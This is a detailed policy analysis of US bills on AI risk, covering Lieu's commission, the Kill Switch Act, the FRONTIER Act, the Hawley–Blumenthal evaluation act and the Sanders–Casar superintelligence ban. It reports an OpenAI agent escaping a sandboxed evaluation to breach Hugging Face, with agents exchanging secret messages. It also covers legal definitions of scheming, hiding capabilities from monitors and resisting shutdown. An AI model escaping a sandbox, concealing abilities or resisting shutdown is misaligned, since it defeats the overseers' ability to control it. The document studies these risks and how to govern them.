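The deadlines for the commission's three reports would have been counted from the day the last member took a seat, so a party leader who was slow to appoint someone could have delayed all three. The commission also would have had no subpoena power. Federal agencies would have had to give it information on request, but if a company refused, the commission could only have notified the relevant committees and investigators. This was a serious weakness because companies hold most of the information about advanced models.

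Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned to introduce a companion bill, and Lieu's office was already calling the legislation "bicameral" in June. Schatz had probably not introduced his version by October, because Lenhart's survey from that month lists Senate bill numbers for several other House bills but not for this one.

### "Risks and possible harms"

Lieu introduced the bill three weeks after the Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction that he had signed. The commission was to ensure that the United States was "mitigating the risks and possible harms of artificial intelligence" while protecting its leadership in the technology. But the bill doesn't mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control.

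Two other phrases come closer to the warning Lieu signed. The first, "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose", describes the kind of system that people who fear loss of control usually have in mind. The second is a call for "long-term guardrails" to keep AI "aligned with values shared by all Americans". A commissioner who feared loss of control could have cited the second phrase as a reason to study the alignment problem, though shared American values sound more like a matter for politicians than for engineers. The bill would have allowed the commission to study extinction but did not require it to.

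The sponsors were no more specific at the launch. In *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023), Lieu said that AI could "cause significant harm if left unchecked and unregulated". Buck said that AI might pose "a great risk for our national security". Schatz spoke of "real risks", and Eshoo of guardrails. These are first-person warnings, but only Buck specified the kind of harm.

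The strongest language in the press release came from a supporter, Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, who wrote that the risks from increasingly powerful AI were "comparable in magnitude to those posed by nuclear weapons and pandemics", the same two dangers named in the extinction statement. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the consumer group Public Citizen also endorsed the bill. All three could probably support it because it didn't commit anyone to a view about which danger was the greatest or how strict the rules should be.

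A news report, which Lieu's office posted as *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), discussed the bill alongside the extinction statement, but the reporter made that connection, not Lieu. Lieu had proposed the commission in January, four months before the statement came out, in an article about car crashes, fake videos and surveillance. Fear of extinction may have made him more eager to pass the bill, but there is little reason to think it gave him the idea. Lenhart thought Congress partly intended that year's proposed councils, commissions and reports to deal with long-term or existential threats. That may be true of some, but this bill's text provides little support for it.

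The list of cosponsors does not reliably show who was worried about AI. Ten members, five from each party, cosponsored Lieu's commission bill, but Brad Sherman, Bill Foster and Beyer did not. Sherman had asked for a national commission on "engineered intelligence" in 2000, and Beyer wanted an agency.

### A new agency or the existing ones

Jay Obernolte, who led the House's 2024 task force on AI with Lieu, became a prominent opponent of a new agency. When the task force published its report that December, he rejected "establishing a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement", according to The Hill. He thought Congress should equip existing regulators, because the danger depends on what people use AI for. For example, he said that something far too risky in a medical device might be "completely benign" in a video game, and that the FDA already knows about medical devices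 (Ripon Society, 2025). Google had made a related argument in 2023, that AI was a new way of causing old problems, such as scams and bias, which the government already had tools to address.

This argument holds up well for the dangers in Lieu's 2023 article but poorly for the one he described in August 2026. An official who enforces employment law can deal with biased hiring software. But a general-purpose model can escape during testing, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Hugging Face. At that stage its developer hasn't yet sold it to a hospital or a game studio, so it doesn't belong to any sector.

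Existing regulators also lack AI specialists, who are scarce and expensive. In Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025), Obernolte proposed giving these agencies a shared "toolbox" of tests and "pools of technical talent" so that each would not have to "reinvent the wheel". That is sensible, but whoever runs the pool would do much of the work of Lieu's agency without any enforcement power.

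Obernolte's June 2026 draft bill with Lori Trahan moved partway toward a central body but would not have created an agency. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that developers volunteer, a legal basis and $100 million a year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Less than three months before the draft, the White House had told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI".

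Lieu had meanwhile moved toward Obernolte's position. The task force they led adopted the principle "Affirm the Use of a Sectoral Regulatory Structure", according to the law firm Steptoe. In 2025 The American Bazaar reported that Lieu favored letting existing agencies like the FDA write AI rules for their own fields. He had earlier used the FDA as his model for a new agency. He may have changed his mind or settled for what a bipartisan task force could agree on.

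### Delay and the record of earlier commissions

In the launch press release, Lieu defended taking the time for a commission by saying that Congress had to be humble, because "there is much we as Members of Congress don't know about AI". If the party leaders met their deadline, the final report would have been due about thirteen and a half months after his bill's enactment. That was fairly quick compared with the more than two years Lieu and his staff had needed to write one bill on facial recognition.

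The bill required the interim report to propose any urgent action, and its second section said that the bill was not meant to stop Congress from legislating before the reports came out. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists supported the bill on that understanding, saying that Congress had to act immediately while the commission worked on strategies for the next decade.

Members who want to wait can point to a pending report. The trade association's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised policymakers for understanding AI "before considering how it might be regulated", an order that suits the companies he represents. Lenhart warned members not to ask understaffed agencies for work already under way or finished, since earlier laws had ordered some similar assessments. She also pointed out that the president could usually set up task forces and advisory committees without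 Congress.

A commission's advice can also go out of date. In a June article, Lieu (2025) wrote that the task force had not discussed general-purpose AI agents in its December 2024 report because they "weren't really a thing yet". A commission that finished its main report in August 2024 would probably have missed them too. It could have added them only in its follow-up report, and would then have closed more than ten months before OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped. An agency would still have been operating, which is a good argument for Lieu's original plan and against substituting a commission for it.

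The closest precedent is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Defense News (2018) described the original proposal as a 15-member panel from defense, commerce, science and intelligence that would recommend ways to grow the American AI industry. Congress created the commission that summer in the annual defense act. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Congress later put some of its recommendations into law.

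Congress has created a commission on AI before and been influenced by it, but that commission is a weaker precedent for Lieu's bill than it seems. It mostly advised the government on how to get more and better AI, which members of Congress agree on more easily than restrictions on companies. It also published its final report in March 2021, more than two and a half years after Congress created it.

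Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, called for an AI commission in October 2026 in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). As precedents, she cited the commission that rethought American intelligence after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a private task force that within six months produced a plan for sharing intelligence. Agencies began to carry out the plan, and the 9/11 Commission later included it in its findings.

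Baird's example shows that experts can work fast, though they were advising a government that had just suffered a disaster and urgently wanted advice. They also mostly studied the government's own agencies, whereas an AI commission would need to know what private companies are doing. Baird wanted Congress to take some measures immediately, without waiting for the commission, including placing independent reviewers inside the companies. She also mentioned the danger that Lieu's bill had left out, arguing that China had its own reasons to avoid "the loss of human control".

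### After 2023

House leaders referred the National AI Commission Act to the Science Committee on the day Lieu introduced it, and LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) records no further action. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Buck had resigned in March 2024 and Eshoo retired when the bill lapsed, so Lieu was the only one of the three leading sponsors still in office. Two of the other cosponsors, Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia Democrat, and Marc Molinaro, a New York Republican, also left the House then.

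Lieu does not appear to have reintroduced the bill. In his June 2025 article, he instead asked the House to turn the task force into a select committee with its own staff, which could hold public hearings and put witnesses under oath. Such a committee could compel answers that his commission could only have requested, but its members would be politicians rather than the outside experts he wanted in 2023.

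In 2026 Lieu was leading a different kind of commission, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which is a panel of House Democrats with no basis in law. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Lieu promised to give Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won the House. In the Senate, Mark Warner and Mike Rounds proposed a commission of lawmakers and industry leaders, which MeriTalk reported would study AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

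The idea of an agency has also returned to the House. In March 2026, Lofgren's office published a summary of a new version of the Online Privacy Act, which would again create a Digital Privacy Agency and would require companies to get people's consent before using their data for machine learning (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026). That September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a much stronger, cabinet-level agency for AI itself as part of their plan to ban superintelligence.

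By then Lieu was focused on the AI Kill Switch Act, which he hoped to pass in the lame-duck session. He was also the presumptive next chair of the House Democratic Caucus, according to his office's *Artificial Intelligence* page. If he still wants a commission or an agency in January 2027, he will be in a much better position to get a vote on it than he was in 2023, when Republicans controlled the House.

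## Bills on testing, disclosure and shutdown

The four bills in the table would have put duties directly on AI companies, while the commission Ted Lieu proposed in 2023 would only have advised Congress. The bills are therefore better evidence of what their sponsors were prepared to do.

| Bill | Sponsor and cosponsors | Introduced | Agency in charge | Daily fines | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
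| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 6881) | Don Beyer; Anna Eshoo and three others | December 22, 2023 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None of its own; FTC penalties apply | House Energy and Commerce Committee; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Josh Hawley; Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn | September 29, 2025 | Department of Energy | At least $1 million | Senate Commerce Committee |
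| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu; Nathaniel Moran | July 23, 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $20 million | House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte; Lori Trahan and four others | July 23, 2026 | Department of Commerce | Up to $10 million per violation | House Energy and Commerce and Science committees |

A sponsor can easily include a frightening definition of loss of control that no later clause uses, so it is more useful to check whether the definition would require anyone to act differently. The wording is weaker evidence of a sponsor's own thinking than those requirements are, because congressional staff often reuse definitions from earlier bills. Lieu's bill, for example, describes a system that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorization, and Hawley's bill from ten months earlier has almost the same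 phrase.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program

In 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley outlined an independent body that would license advanced models. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), has no licensing body, but it is far more explicit about loss of control than Mitt Romney's bill was. Its very broad definition of loss of control ends with a catch-all for any unpredictable behavior "harmful to humanity". It separately defines "scheming behavior" as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its capabilities.

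The bill also defines artificial superintelligence. Such a system must "match or exceed" people across most tasks, which is a lower standard than most people would set and closer to the usual meaning of AGI. It must also be able to work by itself for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that could get around human control.

The testing program would work like this:

1. A company that starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to take part.
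2. On request, it gives the Department of Energy the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves).
3. The department runs classified tests, in which experts attack the model with the skill of a real adversary. The aim is to estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control and scheming.
4. The company receives a formal report on the risks.
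5. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and then updates it every year.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, lies to the department's testers and resists being switched off. The testers would record both, but the company could still release Heron the next day. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires testing for loss of control, but it bans a model's release only if the developer has refused to take part or to hand over information, whatever the test results. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the fines as running for every day a tool operates "without government clearance", but the bill doesn't require clearance. Romney's bill could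 have stopped a model's release, but its test could not cover loss of control.

In 2024 nobody knew how to test reliably for loss of control, which was the best reason for leaving it out of Romney's bill. Hawley and Blumenthal's program would have gathered the evidence first and let Congress decide on licensing later. The program would have had to develop proposals for Congress on managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and assess whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity". Officials would therefore have had a legal duty to study extinction, unlike Lieu's commission.

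*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from Sen. Hawley's office, described the bill as a way to track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The bill's text includes those concerns too. It also counts a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets as an adverse AI incident, which covers both Hawley's 2023 nightmare about corporate power and Blumenthal's about jobs. Hawley put his name to the language on loss of control, but the press release suggests he most wanted voters to hear about other concerns.

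The same breadth makes it hard to interpret Blackburn's support. At the 2023 hearing she talked about privacy and songwriters, and in March 2026 she cosponsored the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her position as a subcommittee chair on the Commerce Committee might be enough to get the bill considered, though industry opposition might still stop it. The committee had taken no action by June, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote.

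### Krishnamoorthi's promise and Beyer's other bill

At the June 2025 hearing on China, Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was "working on" an AGI Safety Act. Transformer quotes him as saying it would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to "comply with laws that apply to humans". *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!*, an online appeal for help with the drafting, noted that he had not introduced the bill yet, and he does not appear to have introduced one with that title since.

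Krishnamoorthi's announcement is good evidence that he took the danger seriously in June 2025, but without a bill text, there is no way to assess what duties it would impose. The bill would have been difficult to draft because laws that apply to people usually depend on intent, and their penalties rely on people wanting to avoid prison. Krishnamoorthi would have had to decide who is responsible when a machine commits a crime, and how an official could tell whether a system shares human values or only behaves well in tests.

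Beyer told a business summit that his role was to make sure colleagues didn't forget existential risk, but a bill he introduced, the U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. It opens with copyright lawsuits, then turns to inaccurate and biased answers about health, loans and housing.

Under the bill, the FTC would have had nine months to write rules on what companies must disclose about their models, such as the sources of their training data. The rules would have applied to large general-purpose models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs. The FTC would also have had to consider asking companies how well their models handle risky questions, on subjects ranging from medicine and elections to "biological or chemical synthesis". That last subject is the closest the bill comes to addressing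 catastrophic risk, and it concerns misuse. Where the bill mentions aligning a model, it means aligning it with the government's voluntary guidelines on managing risk.

Timing may explain this in the 2023 bill, but less so in the 2026 version. Beyer introduced the bill in December 2023, and a few weeks later he told FedScoop he was still trying to learn how real the existential danger was. He was much more definite by 2026, but the bill had not moved toward addressing that danger when he reintroduced it that March with Sara Jacobs and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. In FedScoop he again justified it with rejected housing and loan applications and "faulty medical decisions". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America endorsed it, according to Rep. Jacobs's office (2026). The main change was in whom it covered. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* puts the new threshold at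 10 million monthly users, more than 300 times the old one.

Beyer more likely saw disclosure as something Congress might pass, and few members will object to telling artists whether a company has used their work. He also had to satisfy Eshoo and three other cosponsors in 2023, according to BillTrack50. A reader could not tell from this bill alone that he had thought about extinction.

Brad Sherman's bill has the opposite mismatch. His office describes it as addressing the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, which is as direct as any bill on the subject. But the bill would fund research and wouldn't require companies to do anything about that possibility.

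### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran warned of the danger and proposed a legal duty to address it. Moran had already introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June 2026, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). He said of that bill that he wanted AI to flourish, but "not without human oversight" (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). The Kill Switch Act would add a power to intervene.

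The bill would apply only to the largest companies and models. The House text defines a covered system as one trained with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. A covered company is one that offers such a system to others and made at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year.

The $100 million test is close to the 10²⁶-operation threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the test would gradually let bigger models through. However, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update both definitions every year and could lower the figure without going back to Congress, which neither Romney's bill nor Hawley's allows.

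A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account, and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
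- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarized the last of these as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. The bill's text is broader, because the unintended goal doesn't have to be risky. Its examples, such as a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting or gets hold of its own weights, are serious but not exhaustive.

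Once DHS decided that a covered incident had happened, it could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify its users, and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would verify. Most violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million.

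A switch of this kind works only on computers the company controls. If a model had copied itself to someone else's machines, the developer could shut down the copy on its own computers, but the other would keep running. The bill would be most useful early in a loss of control, before a system had copied itself elsewhere, or for a system that needed more computing power than it could find elsewhere.

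The sponsors' own statements match the text much better than Beyer's do. In his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu said, "Powerful AI systems can go rogue", and added that they can "even resist human intervention". He argued that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as executing financial transactions and controlling transportation. He gave this first-person warning of loss of control a few weeks before his August article. Moran, also speaking for himself, was milder. He said that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", but didn't say that people were likely to lose control.

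Neither of them mentioned extinction. One of their supporters, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, called the bill a great step but said that "more work is needed" on the risk of human extinction. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Would it have applied to the July 2026 breach?

Lieu told reporters that the breach at Hugging Face made the bill urgent. His office claimed in a release that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the breach and a dispute over Anthropic's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out two difficulties: the breach began inside a test, and one of the models involved had not been released.

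The fact that the model is unreleased is probably the smaller problem. The bill makes offering systems to others part of the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system, though Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that are offered to others. OpenAI sells access to other expensive models and earns far more than $500 million a year. On the most natural reading, those sales make OpenAI a covered company, and any of its models that cost enough to train is a covered system, released or not. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the revenue has to come from the same system, and an unreleased model earns nothing. But the bill would then not cover any new model until the year after it went on sale, which its sponsors can't have wanted.

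The exclusion for testing is a more serious obstacle. All four kinds of covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible, since developers ought to provoke bad behavior in the laboratory without having to report it each time. But OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted by Roll Call, that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation" designed to measure how well its models could hack.

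The Act arguably applies because the agent left the evaluation. According to CFO Dive, it escaped what OpenAI called a "sandboxed testing environment", reached the internet and used a vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which does not describe another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". The phrase could cover only activity inside the test environment, which the agent had left, or the whole test procedure, which was still running when the agent broke in.

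Even outside a test, the breach would have had to be one of the four kinds of incident. Nobody reported deaths or $100 million in damage, and public accounts don't describe a refusal to shut down. The other two kinds are concealment, for which the evidence is unclear, and the loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI could have argued against loss of control by saying that it had given the agent the goal of hacking and that only the target was unintended. This defense is weak because escaping a sandbox closely resembles one of the bill's examples, altering "safety restrictions" without permission.

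DHS would therefore have had a reasonable but contestable case. There would have been little left to shut down, however, since Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the intrusion. The 15-day deadline probably would not have brought disclosure much sooner, because OpenAI went public within days of Hugging Face. The Act would have helped mainly through its duty to preserve records and let officials inspect them, which would have made the public account less dependent on OpenAI's blog.

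DHS could not easily fix the testing exclusion through rulemaking. Roll Call reported that the department's cybersecurity agency would determine which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, but the text requires updates only to the definitions of companies and models. Congress itself would have to amend the definition of an incident, for example by ending the exclusion once a system leaves the test environment.

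### The charge that government could abuse the switch

The day after Lieu introduced the bill, the conservative site Townhall attacked it. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) joked about time-traveling robots, but its headline made the serious charge that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Foreign governments had also grown wary of Washington's apparent control over the AI models they used, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to Reuters reporting cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

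Lieu replied that the government had already done this, but badly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu's office wrote that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" instead.

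It is a good argument for a law, but this bill might not have covered the June episode. The researchers had shown that a person could get Fable to help with hacking, which is a misuse risk. The model hadn't resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused a disaster, and the researchers were arguably testing it. A government worried about the next such discovery might well use the export law again, since the bill would leave that law in place.

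The bill restrains officials more than "on a whim" suggests. DHS could issue an order only after an incident, not because it thought a model might be dangerous, and the order would have to be proportionate. DHS would have to explain the order to Congress, and the company could challenge it in a federal appeals court.

Those limits are weaker in the first week, when an order would do the most damage. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS has five days to answer. The order stays in force during that time, and the request fails if DHS doesn't answer. A company that refused to comply for those seven days would risk $140 million in fines. The order has no expiry date. DHS also decides whether an incident has happened, and a company would find it hard to disprove an accusation that its model concealed an "intention".

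The danger of abuse was real in 2026. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued. An administration in such a dispute could be tempted to find an unintended goal in one of the company's models.

Lieu wrote on X that "Humans should be in control, not machines," which answers people who don't fear rogue AI. Townhall's headline was about which humans would be in control, and the best reply to that concern would be a shorter order with faster access to a judge.

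Lieu kept pushing the bill after the election. On November 9 he told Bloomberg Government that it was "a common sense idea" and that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. As of late November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

### The FRONTIER Act's audits and emergency orders

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the other cosponsors as Scott Franklin and Representatives Erin Houchin (an Indiana Republican), Scott Peters (a California Democrat) and Suhas Subramanyam (a Virginia Democrat).

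When the draft came out, Trahan warned that AI's threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" were growing by the day (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte said the new bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Neither of them mentioned loss of control in these quotations, but their bill refers to it twice.

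The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same way as California's law, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. The risk can come from a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The bill also requires developers to report incidents of "loss of control", but doesn't define the term.

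The duties increase with the size of the company:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over 36 months | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
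| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, over the same period | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough |

The auditor and the verifier have different jobs. If a company's plan were to ask Heron whether it is dangerous and believe the answer, an auditor could confirm that the company had followed the plan, but a verifier would have to reject the plan itself. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because verifiers can update their methods, whereas technical standards written into law go out of date.

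The verifiers' standard is debatable, though. A plan is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each, and there is no separate standard for extinction. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, Beyer's "even if" figure, the expected loss would be about eight million lives, but a verifier who expected the model to cure enough diseases could still approve the plan. Some people would accept that trade, but it is strange to leave the decision to a firm that the developer has hired.

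The FRONTIER Act would probably have applied to the Hugging Face breach more clearly than the Kill Switch Act, if the models had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill's exclusion for evaluations applies only to a model that deceives its developer, so a loss of control during an evaluation would still count. The bill also covers models that a company uses internally. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the breach instead of 15 days. It could have argued that the breach was not a true loss of control, since the bill doesn't define the term.

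According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike DHS under Lieu's bill, the secretary could act before an incident, but the threshold is higher, and the breach would probably not have met it. The bill also has better safeguards than Lieu's, since a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so to pass both bills, Congress would have to work out how Lieu's DHS orders fit in.

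The bill's worst flaw is that it would let Commerce raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but not lower it. Officials would have to take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but those advances make dangerous models cheaper to train, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

### A floor or a ceiling for the states

The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act was about preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect children from AI and regulate how people use it.

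This was already narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked state rules on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal ceiling would prevent states from adding stricter rules.

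Developers fairly object to 50 sets of rules for one model. But if the state laws stopped applying on the day of enactment, a company could temporarily have fewer duties than before, because these federal rules would take effect later. Companies would have at least a year to publish their plans, and they would not have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce had licensed one that was available.

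Lieu was open to preemption in principle. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". In November 2026 he asked the industry whether it wanted the federal government to do the job or "50 states to do it". But he said he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling, as the FRONTIER Act did.

On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary that moved toward his position. Under it, the bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law and override weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". A week later there was still no bill text. The wording will matter because a state law can have a stricter reporting deadline but a weaker audit requirement, and somebody will have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. The summary came from Trahan's office and doesn't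 show that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, had agreed to the change. Lieu, meanwhile, was drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill that also included a federal floor.

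## The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bills written by Ted Lieu, Josh Hawley and Jay Obernolte would instead let companies keep building more powerful AI, subject to tests, audits or emergency orders.

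### Title, text and number

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic, so the post could not have prompted it. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but he had published only a summary and called the legislation "forthcoming" in his press release. The release also gives the wrong title for the bill once, "Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act".

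The bill's full text came out on September 23. That afternoon, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as "as-yet unnumbered". Two days later, Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, wrote that Sanders and Casar had introduced it on the 23rd. Both accounts can be right, because a bill gets its number only after a member submits it.

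Axios called Casar a cosponsor, but as a representative he would sponsor the House companion bill. Forkast correctly reported in early September that the proposal had no cosponsors, but this is weak evidence of how much support it had, since members can't cosponsor a bill before it is introduced.

### What the sponsors said the danger was

In late 2025 Sanders had raised loss of control mostly as a question, but by September 2026 he was asserting the risk. On September 10 he wrote that there was "a very real possibility" that AI more intelligent than people "could escape our control with catastrophic consequences", according to Common Dreams. When he unveiled the bill's text, he said that the future of humanity was at stake. He compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff and said, "You hit the brakes."

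This is a first-person warning of loss of control, and the remark about humanity's future makes it existential in the broad sense. He gave smaller examples on a call with reporters, where he spoke of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and of damage to democratic institutions and the financial system.

Casar said that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", according to Bernie Sanders's office. He complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", although companies had already built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". He too warned of loss of control in his own words, but he did not mention extinction.

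Sanders and Casar's main evidence was the Hugging Face breach. According to the press release, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective". A language model can produce eerie sentences without any intent behind them, so the break-in itself is much better evidence than the messages. The release also mentions that people have used AI to create new viruses, which is a misuse risk.

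Sanders and Casar argued that they were only holding AI companies to their word. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. But those promises let each company decide when it has reached that point, whereas the bill would have Congress decide that the companies have already reached it.

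### How the ban would work

The bill's main provisions, as Stan, Roll Call and Sanders's office describe them, fit together like this:

1. Definition. A system is superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
2. Ban. Nobody may build or deploy such a system.
3. Pause. Development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, stops at once. It can resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
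4. Department. After the pause, a company needs a charter from this cabinet-level department to build or sell advanced AI. It has to submit a plan before development and get approval before release. The department monitors systems throughout, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts advises it.
5. Penalties. People who violate or try to get around the ban or the pause face up to 20 years in prison. Companies face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", in which a court dissolves the business.
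6. Other countries. The department works with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the government uses tools such as export controls to the same end.

The sponsors say the prison term is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act relies on fines instead.

The pause would apply at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Mitt Romney's framework and in Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill. The data center that would need 87 days to train Heron, the imaginary model from those examples, would pass 10²⁵ operations in less than three days. The pause would therefore cover many models that the other proposals would not.

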